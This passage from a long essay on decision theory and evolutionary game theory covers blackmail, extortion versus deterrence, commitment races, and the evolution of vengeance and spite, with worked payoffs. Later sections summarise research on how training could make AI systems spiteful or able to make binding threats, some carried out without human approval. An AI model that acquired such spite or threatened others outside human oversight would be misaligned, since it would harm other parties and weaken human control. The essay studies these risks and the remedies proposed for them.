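The theory does not favour punishing every defector. It gives Ann no reason to punish Ben if he submitted DefectBot, because her policy could not have influenced him. The limited desire that MacIntosh recommends also gives her no reason to punish him in this case.

### Whether a better average makes the act rational

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz explains why Yudkowsky and Soares's paper did not convince him when he refereed it. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for one payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you know you will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under functional decision theory you should refuse, because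 blackmailers rarely approach people who would refuse. Schwarz objects that this is irrelevant once the demand has arrived, because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

Schwarz also doubts that functional decision theorists do better than causal ones, since the result depends on how one compares them. If both have received the demand, the causal theorist loses a dollar and the functional theorist is ruined. The ranking of Ann's two policies also depends on the comparison. She does equally well under both when Ben cooperates, and better by letting him off when he defects. Punishing does better only if one counts how often he defects under each policy. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count this, but he denies that it settles what the agent ought to do on a particular occasion. He adds that the engineer would avoid functional decision theory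 in a world where somebody punished agents for following it.

Yudkowsky and Soares would call that world unfair. One can always invent a predictor who rewards a silly method, such as choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people will do, not to how they decide, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. Schwarz answers that there is no neutral standard of fairness. A causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the result depends on what is already in the box, which she can't control.

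Readers of Schwarz's post also replied that if the blackmailer never made mistakes, a person who would refuse could never receive the demand, so the case in which she loses would be impossible. If he does make mistakes, that case is possible but rare. Schwarz answered that he had meant a blackmailer who sometimes makes mistakes, and that an average over a whole population is the wrong test.

The other reply was that the victim may be only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz was sure that he was real. The reply is more persuasive if Ben predicts Ann by simulating her in such detail that she can't tell whether she is the simulation. Suppose she thinks there is a one-half chance that she is, and she cares about the real Ann's payoff. If she is real, punishing Ben lowers that payoff by 1. If she is simulated, punishing him leads the real Ben to cooperate, which raises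 it by at least 3. Punishing him therefore has a positive expected value, even under causal decision theory. But this argument is weak for ordinary people, who judge one another by faces and reputations.

The averages show which policy Ann should want to have, but they don't refute Lewis's view that a good policy can require an irrational act. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict on the blackmail case from neutral premises.

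The disagreement also matters less in practice than it seems. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that causal decision theorists can get the same benefits by committing in advance, for example by submitting a program that reads its opponent's code. The two theories give different advice mainly to people who had no chance to commit before the other side made its prediction.

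### How deterrence resembles extortion

Suppose Ann and Ben now have a third option, "nuke", which gives them both −100 if either chooses it. Ben moves after seeing Ann's policy, which specifies her response to each move he might make. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes strategies this way and calls the policy in the last row "nuclear blackmail".

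| Ann's policy | If Ben cooperates | If Ben defects | Ben's best reply | Payoffs (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 2, 2 |
| Deterrence | Cooperate | Nuke | Cooperate | 2, 2 |
| Extortion | Defect | Nuke | Cooperate | 3, −1 |

Deterrence and extortion involve the same response to defection, and Ann would regret carrying it out in either case. They differ only in how she treats Ben if he does what she wants. If Ben predictably gives in to whatever policy he sees, Ann gets 3 from extortion and 2 from deterrence. A functional decision theorist who cares only about her own payoff should therefore extort.

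Reasoning in this way helps agents get what they already want, but it does not make them kind to one another. Ann cooperates with a twin because her own payoff depends on it. If Ben had submitted CooperateBot, she would defect and take the 3. If he could not tell a sincere assurance from a false one, she would have reason to give him a false one. When she could safely treat him badly, she will treat him well only if she cares about him.

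Better prediction can therefore leave agents worse off. Lin and colleagues cite research showing that players who can simulate each other can start to cooperate if distrust was the only obstacle, but that simulation can also lower welfare by making new threats possible.

### Whether to give in to extortion

If Ben treats Ann's extortion policy as fixed, he should cooperate, because −1 is better than −100. Causal and evidential decision theory both support this. Under functional decision theory, he also has to ask whether she would have threatened him if she had expected him to refuse.

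Suppose Ann always threatens people who would give in, and threatens those who would refuse with probability *r*. When she makes no threat, both players defect and get 0. A policy of giving in is worth −1 to Ben and a policy of refusing is worth −100*r*, so refusing is better only if *r* is below 1 percent. To choose refusal, Ben needs to be very sure that Ann can predict his policy and that her prediction affects whether she threatens him.

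Ann also takes a risk, because she gains 3 if Ben gives in but loses 100 if he refuses. The threat is worth making only if the chance that he gives in is above 100/103, or about 97 percent. If more than 3 percent of people would refuse and she can't tell which ones, she should threaten nobody, so the people who would refuse also protect those who would give in.

Extortion is easier when the threat costs less to carry out. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can pay $500 to destroy all of Bob's money, and threatens to do so unless he sends her $1,000. The threat is worthwhile for Alice if more than a third of people in Bob's position would pay. Bob does better with a policy of refusing if it brings the chance of a threat below 10 percent.

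### Whether to nuke a rock

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a LessWrong post, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's general argument for refusing to give in to threats. A rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, since it could always behave like one. If Ann faces a rock that always defects, she gains nothing by threatening to nuke it, because it cannot give in. Ben would therefore be better off as a rock than as someone who responds to threats. He should still be able to respond to offers, so that he can move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Yudkowsky makes an exception for opponents who want to punish particular ways of making decisions and will accept a loss to do it.

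The post replies that an extortionist can have an ordinary reason to nuke rocks. If she spared them, her other victims would turn themselves into rocks. Destroying one occasionally convinces the rest to keep paying. She has then become a kind of rock herself, one that always plays aggressively, and Yudkowsky's reasoning seems to imply that Ben should give in to her.

With the payoffs used here, Ann loses 100 on each rock and gains 3 from each victim who pays, so she needs more than 33 paying victims per rock to profit. If nearly everyone pays, nuking rocks can be profitable, and anyone who becomes a rock gets −100. If more than about 3 percent of people are rocks, the policy loses money and she has reason to abandon it. Each situation can sustain itself. Yudkowsky's advice is sound when there are enough rocks, but when nearly everyone pays it is ruinous, at least for someone who follows it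 alone.

In this game, Ann doesn't need to nuke rocks, or punish people who can't respond, if she only wants mutual cooperation. If Ben tries to escape her influence by turning himself into a rock that always defects, a reciprocal Ann defects too. He gets 0 instead of the 2 he could have had, so he has no reason to do it. An extortionist's victim gets −1 if he pays and 0 if he becomes a rock that she spares, so she does need to punish rocks to keep him from becoming one.

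In other games an honest person may need to do it as well. A thief who cannot respond to threats could steal freely if everyone thought it pointless to punish him. If he made himself that way because he expected mercy, a known policy of punishing such thieves might have stopped him, but the policy would have made no difference if he had always been that way. A functional decision theorist would therefore need to know how he became unresponsive to threats, which the thief has good reason to hide.

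### Three proposed dividing lines

A definition that separated deterrence from extortion would help. Defining a threat as a conditional plan to harm both sides doesn't separate them, because every punishment that also harms the punisher fits. *Is that a threat?*, a philosophical paper with a game-theoretic account of threatening, distinguishes conditional, categorical and covert threats, but Ann's deterrence and her extortion are both conditional.

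Gauthier needed a dividing line because constrained maximization seems to reward threats. Suppose a robber will spare Ann's life if she sincerely promises to pay him tomorrow. By Gauthier's later test, she should keep the promise, since paying leaves her better off than if she had not promised and been killed. Robbers who could tell that she would keep such a promise would have reason to seek her out.

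Threats can also distort an otherwise fair bargain. Suppose Ann and Ben agree to whatever deal gives both of them the same gain over having no deal. If they would otherwise both defect, each gains 2 by cooperating. Now suppose Ben commits to defecting if they reach no deal, then giving up 1 to lower Ann's payoff by 3, as in the game with punishment. Without a deal, she would get −3 and he would get −1. The deal with equal gains now gives her 0.5 and him 2.5, so his threat lowers her payoff by 1.5 and raises his by 0.5, even though he never carries it out.

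In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier tried to prevent this by restricting where bargaining can start. Roughly, nobody may improve his own position by making another person worse off than she would have been without him. This suggests that a threat is extortion if giving in leaves the target worse off than if the two had never interacted. The test works for Ann's policies, because Ben would get 0 without her, −1 under extortion and 2 under deterrence. But if Ben is drowning and Ann will throw him a rope only if he signs over everything he owns, the test fails to count this as extortion, because he would die without her. The result can also depend on whether one imagines the interaction ending now or never having begun. A borrower whose lender threatens to take back his house would be better off if the lender vanished today, but perhaps not if they had never met.

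Another proposal is that punishment enforces what people owe each other, while extortion demands something more. This gives a sensible result for the lender, and for Ann if a drowning man has a right to a rope. Schwarz's blackmail cases are harder to classify this way. Suppose a woman has discovered a man's secret. She has a right to publish it, and he has a right to give her money, but threatening to publish unless he pays is still blackmail.

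This test also depends on people agreeing about what they owe. Suppose Ann thinks profits should be split equally, while Ben thinks they should be split according to how much work each person did. If both have resolved to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, each may sincerely regard the other as the extortionist. Decision theory can't settle their dispute, because it applies to agents with any preferences.

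The remaining proposal is to classify a policy by why it exists. A bank that repossesses houses gets its money back by doing so, and would do it even if the prospect of losing a house never made anyone pay on time. An extortionist would have no reason to nuke Ben if nobody ever gave in. The distinction is useful to Ben because a policy of refusing could prevent the extortionist's threat, but it wouldn't stop the bank from taking his house.

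But deterrence also exists only because of the response it is meant to produce. If potential defectors ignored punishment, Ann would have no reason to lose 1 by punishing them. If Ben resolves to ignore every threat that people make only to influence him, he will also ignore her warning, and if she cooperates, he will defect and take 3. The test also misses some obvious extortionists, such as a fanatic who would nuke anyone who resisted him even if nobody ever gave in. His policy does not depend on how people respond, but he is still extorting those who give in.

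### The race to commit first

If Ben will give in to any commitment he learns about, Ann should make hers before he makes his. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose entirely by expected consequences have an incentive to commit themselves as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. Such agents don't care whether their options result from someone's earlier malice, so they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to anyone who has credibly threatened them. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. If both throw out their wheels before either sees the other do it, they crash.

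Suppose Ann and Ben must each decide whether to adopt the extortion policy or accommodate, and neither can see the other's choice. If one extorts and the other accommodates, the extorter gets 3 and the other gets −1. If both accommodate, they cooperate and get 2 each. If both extort, each sees the other defect, and both get −100. Let *y* be the probability Ann assigns to Ben accommodating. Her expected payoff is 3*y* − 100(1 − *y*) if she extorts and 2*y* − (1 − *y*) if she accommodates, so she should extort only if *y* is above 99 percent. If the worst outcome were −4 instead of −100, the threshold would be 75 percent.

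These thresholds are high, but Ann and Ben might both exceed them. If each were 99.5 percent sure that the other would accommodate, both would get −100, even though each had chosen sensibly given their beliefs.

Some people reply that a sensible agent would never reward someone for committing first, so racing to commit gains nothing. An updateless agent, for example, follows the policy that looked best before it learned what the other side had done, so it can ignore a commitment made to exploit it. DiGiovanni argues that this doesn't solve the problem. If Ann and Ben both refuse to let the other's demands influence them, they are playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves. Each still has reason to demand more if they expect the other to back down, and the two may start with different expectations.

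DiGiovanni makes the same point about committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones with a set probability. Ann's commitment gives Ben a reason to be fair only if he adjusts his policy to hers. She has deliberately not adjusted her policy to his, so she can't be confident that he will adjust his to hers. She also can't assume that being fair herself ensures that he will be, even if they accept the same decision theory, because they may interpret the situation differently and rely on different evidence. DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more opponents will accept fair demands, which makes such demands less risky.

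Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni are mainly concerned with advanced AI systems, which might be able to bind themselves much more firmly than people can. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also discusses how commitment devices could help such systems trust one another but would make extortion more credible. Even a threat with a good purpose could be disastrous if a system could carry it out without human approval, for example after a false alarm from a nuclear submarine's warning system.

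### What nobody has formalised

Functional decision theory is incomplete. To decide whether to punish Ben, Ann has to consider what would happen if her rule gave each possible output. But the rule is a mathematical function with only one output for her situation, so all but one of these suppositions are impossible. In ordinary logic, anything follows from an impossible supposition. If the rule's actual output is to punish, then "if the output were to let Ben off, he would defect" and "if the output were to let Ben off, he would cooperate" are both trivially true. Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to assign probabilities under such suppositions, and that they identify this as the main open question for their theory.

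Simple examples can avoid the problem by stipulating how Ben responds to each of Ann's policies, as the table of 100 meetings did. This isn't possible if each of them is predicting the other. Ann's refusal to give in discourages Ben's threats only if his policy depends on hers. If her policy depends on his instead, his commitment to threaten discourages her from refusing. The theory would need a rule for deciding which policy depends on which, and no such rule is generally accepted.

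Program games avoid this difficulty because each player submits a program with a definite text, so we can work out what each pair of programs will do. But when a player can make a harsh enough threat, Tennenholtz's theorem allows extortion as well as cooperation.

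## Whether a taste for revenge or spite can pay

Under functional decision theory, a self-interested Ann punishes Ben because doing so is part of her best policy. A vengeful Ann doesn't need that theory to justify punishment, because punishing him gives her something she wants. But it can be rational to act on a taste that is bad to have. To find out whether a taste for revenge is useful to Ann, we have to count only her original payoff, without any satisfaction she gets from Ben's loss.

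### Anger as a commitment

Suppose Ann moves first, Ben sees her move and replies, and Ann may then give up 1 to reduce his payoff by 3. If Ben can see that she enjoys harming defectors, he expects 0 from defecting against her and 2 from cooperating, so he cooperates, and she gets 2 without punishing anyone. If he can't see it and assumes she is self-interested, he defects. She then punishes him, though her taste for doing so did not deter him, and ends up with −2, while a self-interested Ann would have stopped at −1.

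The economists Jack Hirshleifer (1987) and Robert Frank (1988) developed the idea that emotions can act as commitments. An angry person carries out threats that a calculating person would drop, so people who know her temper have reason to treat her well. *Equilibrium vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2009) builds on this work with a model in which people are selfish until someone betrays their trust, and then want to hurt that person.

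Ann's taste for revenge deters Ben only because she wouldn't punish him for cooperating. If she enjoyed everybody's losses, she would punish him whatever he did. He would get −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so he would defect, and the better he understood her character, the surer he would be that defecting was better.

Visible kindness would not protect Ann either, at least with these payoffs. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) model people who give a weight δ to the other player's payoff and 1 − δ to their own, and who can see each other's weights. Cooperation evolves in some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma because moderately altruistic people cooperate with altruists and defect against the selfish. But in Ann and Ben's game, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's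 by 3. Anyone with a δ above one quarter therefore cooperates whatever the other player does, and anyone below it always defects. Since no one cooperates only with altruists, selfish players can safely exploit them.

To benefit from a taste for revenge, a person must also be able to do some damage. In *Hold-up*, Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen (2009) studied investors whose partners can take advantage of them once the money is committed. They predicted that a desire for revenge helps the investor only if she controls the proceeds of the investment, and an experiment supported this.

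### When the taste is hidden

Even if Ben can't tell who is vengeful, he may know how common vengeful people are. Let *x* be their share of the people in Ann's position. If he defects against someone who cooperated, he expects a payoff of 3 − 3*x*, so he cooperates if *x* is above one third. Everyone in Ann's position then gets 2, including those who would never punish him.

The group benefits from this, but vengeful people do worse than self-interested ones. Suppose people in Ben's position defect by mistake 5 percent of the time. Self-interested people then average 1.85 and vengeful people 1.80, because only the vengeful lower their own payoff by punishing the mistakes. If more successful types become more common, the vengeful share shrinks to one third, at which point Ben stops cooperating with anyone.

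Economists call this kind of analysis the indirect evolutionary approach, and usually trace it to a 1992 paper by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari. Players do whatever best satisfies their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) uses this approach to study how outcomes depend on whether players can see one another's preferences. A stable outcome must be efficient if they can, and must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs if they can't. In the second case, every strict equilibrium, meaning one in which any player who switched alone would do worse, is stable.

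Mutual defection in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma is a strict equilibrium, so it is stable when preferences are hidden. When preferences are visible, newcomers can undermine it with the "secret handshake", which means defecting against the existing population and cooperating with each other. They get 0 against the existing population, the same as everyone else, and 2 with each other.

When players can partly observe each other's preferences, rare but clear signals can affect stability more than frequent but vague ones. Dekel and colleagues found that a strict equilibrium may become unstable if players receive a signal that fully reveals the other's preferences, even very rarely. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that if the signals contain almost no information, all strict equilibria remain stable however often players receive them.

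### When people can partly read one another

Friedman and Singh studied whether vengeance could survive in a large population where people make mistakes and misjudge each other. In their game, the first player can keep to herself, which gives both players 0, or trust the second. If he cooperates, each gets 1. If he betrays her, he gets 2 and she gets −1, and she can then give up some of her own payoff to reduce his. In their main example, a vengeful player gives up 2 to reduce a traitor's payoff by 4. Players make the wrong move 5 percent of the time and misjudge whether someone is vengeful 10 percent of the time.

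Which type does better depends on how many vengeful people there are. The table gives average material payoffs in three of the equilibria. When vengeful people are rare, either of the first two can occur.

| Share of first players who are vengeful | What second players try to do | Vengeful players get | Others get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3.6% | Betray everyone | −0.140 | −0.045 |
| 0.2% to 13.6% | Cooperate only with those who look vengeful | 0.418 | −0.036 |
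| Above 75% | Cooperate with everyone | 0.760 | 0.855 |

In the second row, looking vengeful makes it safe to trust, so the vengeful do much better and their share rises. In the third row, second players are afraid to betray anyone, and the vengeful do worse because they still punish mistakes, so their share falls back towards 75 percent. At 75 percent, one in four of the people who look harmless is vengeful. Betraying someone who looks harmless gains 1 and carries a one-quarter risk of losing 4, so second players are indifferent between betraying them and not.

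The two types can then coexist. By Friedman and Singh's formulas, if about 8 percent of second players betray people who look harmless, both types average about 0.73. The vengeful lose more by taking revenge, but they make up for it by losing less to betrayal. First players of both types do much better than they would in a population without vengeance, where nobody dares to trust.

Friedman and Singh also let the strength of the taste for revenge evolve, assuming that stronger vengefulness is easier to see. They find two long-run equilibria. In one, vengeful and peaceful people coexist, and people usually gain from trust. In the other, nobody is vengeful, and people gain from trust only by accident. The first can exist even when people make mistakes fairly often, but the second always exists.

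It is therefore hard to explain how vengeance got started, since a weak taste for revenge puts a person at a disadvantage without deterring anyone in a large population. Friedman and Singh suggest that it began in small groups, and *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups* (2003) examines how group norms might have helped. Herold's *The Evolution of Reciprocal Preferences in a Haystack Model* shows that a willingness to punish can survive in small groups even when nobody can see it, if the groups form at random and occasionally mix. This willingness either takes over the whole population or disappears, while a willingness to reward kindness survives only alongside selfishness.

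Mimicry is a further difficulty. A peaceful person who looks vengeful would do best, since she would deter betrayal without the losses that come from taking revenge. Friedman and Singh compare such people to viceroy butterflies, which resemble the toxic monarch. If there were many of them, a fierce appearance would no longer indicate a vengeful person. Friedman and Singh leave this problem open for large populations. It seems to me the weakest point in the case for vengeance as a commitment, because their model assumes that fierce people are easier to recognise.

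A record of past retaliation is harder to fake than an angry face. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* finds that retaliation can deter others if people can learn, at some cost, whom others have recently punished. A self-interested person could also build such a record, so the finding explains why people punish but doesn't show that they need to enjoy it.

### Tastes that experience would otherwise wear away

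Even when a reputation for punishing would benefit Ann, she might fail to learn this. In *Evolution of flexibility and rigidity in retaliatory punishment*, Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) studied a game between a thief and a victim who can retaliate at a loss to themselves. They used evolutionary analysis and simulations of agents that learn from reward.

A victim who learns only from her own payoffs may give up retaliating before the thief gives up stealing, because each retaliation sets her back immediately and benefits her only later, if he changes his behaviour. If she finds retaliation rewarding in itself, she keeps going, and a thief who learns from experience discovers that robbing her isn't worth it. Selection can therefore favour inflexible punishment and flexible theft. *Flexible theft and resolute punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman, 2014) had described the same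 combination three years earlier.

This explanation works only if the thief is the one who learns and he meets his victim often enough to do so. If he is as inflexible as she is, her persistence only adds to her losses.

Punishment does not always teach people to cooperate. In a trust experiment described in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, 44 percent of those whose partner defected in the first round paid to punish him. The punished players sent less money, not more, when it was their turn to trust in the second round. This counts against the idea that punishment reforms people, at least quickly. It is weaker evidence about deterrence, which works on people who cooperate because they expect punishment, and so are never punished.

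### Punishment aimed at cooperators

The vengeful agents discussed so far punish only defectors. But in Falk and colleagues' experiment in Zurich, many defectors punished cooperators when doing so was cheap. Most early models of the evolution of punishment left this possibility out.

Earlier models had found that punishment and cooperation could evolve together if players interacted mainly with their neighbours. In *Anti-social punishment can prevent the co-evolution of punishment and cooperation*, Rand, Armao and colleagues (2010) found that this was no longer assured once defectors could also punish cooperators. Rand and Nowak then studied a game in which people could contribute to a common project, contribute nothing or stay out altogether. Evolution favoured punishing cooperators, and punishment did not promote cooperation. *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*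 (2012) extends the argument to populations divided into groups.

Ann and Ben's payoffs show why this can happen. Suppose everyone defects and punishes anyone who cooperates. A newcomer who cooperates gets −1 and then loses another 3, so punishment makes cooperation even less attractive. Punishment lowers the payoff of departing from what most people do, whatever that is. The optimistic results depended on the assumption that only defectors could be punished.

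That assumption was too generous, but dropping it does not always favour defection. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) allowed every possible strategy in their game. Coordinated punishment of defectors could still emerge, although anti-social and opportunistic behaviour limited how long it lasted. *The social benefits of “anti-social” punishment* reports that conditional cooperators can even sustain cooperation by punishing people who cooperate unconditionally, much as the cooperation coalition did in Glass's tournament.

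### When harming anyone pays

General spite was useless to Ann because it gave Ben no reason to cooperate, but it can help her in a contest scored by rank. Suppose Ann and Ben have both cooperated and have 2 each, and a prize goes to whoever finishes with more. If Ann gives up 1 to reduce Ben's total by 3, she wins by 1 to −1, even though Ben has done nothing wrong. Ben has the same incentive, so both may do this and end up tied at −2.

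The advantage disappears as the number of rivals grows. If Ann harms Ben in a group of *n* and success depends on her payoff compared with the average of the others, her relative position changes by −1 + 3/(*n* − 1). She gains half a unit in a group of three, breaks even in a group of four, and loses in any larger group, because the bystanders also gain relative to Ben but give up nothing themselves.

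For biologists, the general condition for spite to succeed is that spiteful individuals mostly interact with individuals who behave differently from them, according to *Signals and Spite in Fluctuating Populations*. This can happen simply because a population is small. A spiteful animal never meets itself, so its victims are slightly less likely to be spiteful than a random member of the population. Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, argue that the same kind of pairing can help explain fair offers in the ultimatum game.

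Spite can also pay when nobody keeps track of past behavior, if rivals respond to aggression by backing down. Suppose two firms sell the same product, production is free, and the price is 120 minus their total output. If both care only about profit, each makes 40 units and earns 1,600. But suppose one firm has a spiteful owner, who counts a third of her rival's profit as a loss to herself. She produces more in order to hurt him. If he can predict this, his most profitable response is to cut back to 36 units while she makes 48. The price is then 36, so she earns 1,728, more than she would have earned without the spite.

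| | Rival cares only about profit | Rival is equally spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| Owner cares only about profit | 1,600 | 1,296 |
| Owner is spiteful | 1,728 | 1,350 |

The table gives the owner's own profit. She earns more by being spiteful whichever kind of rival she has, but two spiteful owners earn less than two ordinary ones, so the choice of whether to be spiteful is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. If her rival couldn't see her spite, he would go on making 40 units, and she would earn only about 1,556. Spite therefore pays here only if the rival can see it, as with vengeance in Ann's game.

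The economist Alex Possajennikov showed in 2000 that selection favours spite in a family of games that includes this one, and altruism in related games where each player's activity helps the other. But he considered only players who respond to each other's preferences. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, added players who stick to a fixed action. With these players included, spite can persist, but it is no longer the only possible result. If every firm always makes 40 units, a spiteful newcomer earns 1,556 against them while they earn 1,600 from each other, so spite cannot spread. Firms that always make 45 can also enter a spiteful population, because they earn the same 1,350 as everyone else.

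DiGiovanni and colleagues then penalized players for complicated ways of deciding. In a single game, working out a best reply is penalized more than always doing the same thing, so even a tiny penalty eliminates spite and altruism, and everyone makes 40 units. The result changes when players face many different games. Someone with fixed actions may need a separate rule for each game, whereas someone who knows how much she cares about other people's payoffs can work out what to do in all of them. If the penalty for separate rules is large enough, players with the general preference win.

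DiGiovanni and colleagues tested this by simulating ten players who faced two games. When one game was strongly harmful and the other slightly beneficial, the population became spiteful even if the harmful game made up only about a tenth of their interactions. Apparently, a few harmful games could make players spiteful in the beneficial ones too. However, the simulations penalized each extra rule 100 or 200 times as heavily as reasoning. The researchers admit that this may look unrealistic, but argue that a player develops the ability to reason only once, while it has to keep learning new rules. They also assume that players know each other's preferences.

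The cost of complexity also matters for the secret handshake. Among the spiteful firms, newcomers could make 45 units against everyone else, earning 1,350, and 30 against each other, earning 1,800. This is why Dekel and colleagues conclude that visible preferences lead to efficiency. But the newcomers need a more elaborate rule than their rivals do, and if that rule costs enough, wasteful behaviour can survive.

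The ability to recognise other people's characters also needs an explanation. Forber and Smead (2016), in *The coevolution of recognition and social behavior*, modelled populations in which recognition evolves along with the behaviour it guides. Recognition evolved and remained stable when individuals used it to decide whom to harm, but deteriorated when they used it to decide whom to help. One reason may be that checking brings little benefit once nearly everyone is helpful. Their companion paper, *The Evolution of Spite, Recognition, and Morality*, found that some recognition abilities can support both altruism and spite, but that others can evolve only with spite.

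These results cast some doubt on the hope that better recognition will mainly help cooperators find each other. But the harm in the models is selective, and resembles vengefulness or hostility to outsiders more than a wish to see everybody suffer. The results also depend on letting recognition evolve under selection instead of assuming that players have it.

### How training could make AI systems spiteful

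Macé and colleagues describe four routes by which the training of AI systems could reproduce pressures like these.

Spite could be useful as a commitment. If systems train together and can learn about one another's goals, one that will accept heavy losses in a conflict may get its way more often. Games like Chicken encourage such commitments, because each player does best to back down when the other won't. Macé and colleagues note that spite is less likely to develop this way if the systems can't observe each other's preferences.

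The second route works even if other agents can't see the taste for spite. If developers keep whichever system scores highest against the others, lowering a rival's score helps a system as much as raising its own. The system could learn to value harming rivals for its own sake, as a player might in a contest scored by rank.

Systems can also learn spite from people. Someone who demonstrates how to negotiate may retaliate even when it does her no good, and a system that imitates her may acquire the motive along with the behaviour. Finally, a system may generalise badly from training that gave it little or no reason for spite. For example, if systems in training learn to cooperate under a threat of permanent retaliation and none ever defects, the threat is never carried out, so training never penalises a threat that is too harsh. A simple desire to hurt defectors might also be easier to learn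 than a rule for working out which punishments are useful.

Macé and colleagues think something similar may have happened in people. A review of revenge research that they quote found that people deciding on a punishment give more weight to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent another. Vengeful people also often feel less safe than others, which would be odd if they took revenge for protection. Even if vengefulness evolved because it deterred attacks, people seem to pursue revenge well beyond that purpose.

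These are hypotheses about training, and when Macé and colleagues published them in 2023, they left concrete tests for spite to future work. Their proposed remedies follow from the four routes. Developers could judge systems by their absolute scores, reward them for benefiting others, leave out unnecessary zero-sum games, and remove vengeful examples from the data. They could also search for situations that provoke a system into acting spitefully, and penalise that behaviour.

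Developers who want to remove spite may still want a system to punish some uncooperative behaviour, but a system that punishes to deter can look exactly like one that enjoys punishing. Removing spite could also leave a well-meaning system open to exploitation if rivals see that it has become less willing to fight. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals will often know too little about a system's preferences to react to the change.

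## Misread intentions, feuds and proportionate retaliation

Two players can keep harming each other even if neither is vengeful or spiteful. Suppose Ann and Ben play the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and both use Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. This strategy became famous for winning the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

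Suppose they have been cooperating, but in one round Ann wrongly believes that Ben defected. The table shows the next six rounds, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's move | D | C | D | C | D | C | |
| Ben's move | C | D | C | D | C | D | |
| Ann's payoff | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 6 |
| Ben's payoff | −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 6 |

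In round 1, Ann defects in response to a defection that never happened. Ben sees no reason for her defection, so he defects in round 2. By then Ann has seen him cooperate and is cooperating again, so his defection looks unprovoked to her. Each gets 6 instead of 12, and each believes that the other started it. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review, says that two such players have no real hope of escaping this deadlock.

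Only another mistake can break the pattern, and it may make things worse. If the player due to defect cooperates by accident, both return to cooperating, but if the other player defects by accident, both go on defecting. When every move has the same small chance of going wrong, two Tit for Tat players eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes. Each then averages 1 per round instead of 2, however rare the mistakes are.

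Other rules recover better or worse from the same misreading. The totals below again cover the six rounds after it.

| Rule that both players use | Ann's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|
| Defect forever after any defection | 3 | −1 |
| Tit for Tat | 6 | 6 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift: cooperate if both made the same move last time, otherwise defect | 11 | 7 |
| Tit for Two Tats: defect only after two defections in a row | 12 | 12 |

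Tit for Two Tats ignores a single misreading, but an opponent can exploit this by defecting every other round. He would average 2.5 and leave Ann with 0.5.

Ann could instead forgive at random, which makes her harder to exploit. If she retaliates against a defection with probability *r*, Ben gains 1 by defecting and loses an average of 3*r* in the next round. If he values the next round as much as this one, *r* only has to be above one third to deter him. If both players retaliate 40 percent of the time, a misreading lowers their combined payoff by about 1.3 on average before they return to cooperation, whereas under Tit for Tat they lose 2 in every round. But if Ann misreads one move in eight, *r* has to be above 44 percent to deter Ben.

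Another approach is Contrite Tit for Tat, in which a player who defected by mistake accepts the retaliation without retaliating in turn. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) notes that this requires public information about who is in good standing. Ann and Ben don't have that information, since neither knows that she misread him. The paper proposes a rule that corrects errors without randomness or public records and still prevents repeated exploitation.

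### How people respond to noise

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people handle such mistakes. In a laboratory at Harvard, 384 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with anonymous partners. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players knew when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had. Cooperating cost a player 2 and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment.

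When the partner gained only 3, no equilibrium supported cooperation, and people cooperated 32 percent of the time, compared with 49 to 61 percent in the other three treatments. The table gives percentages for the treatment with the largest gain, in which the researchers also varied the error rate.

| Chance that the computer reverses a move | Cooperated right after a partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after retaliating | Cooperated overall |
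|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 19 | 78 |
| 1 in 16 | 77 | 47 | 82 |
| 1 in 8 | 66 | 32 | 59 |

People were much slower to retaliate when a defection might have been an accident, and many later gave this as their reason. Those who gave more money to a stranger in a later game were no more likely to overlook a first defection, so general kindness doesn't seem to explain their forgiveness.

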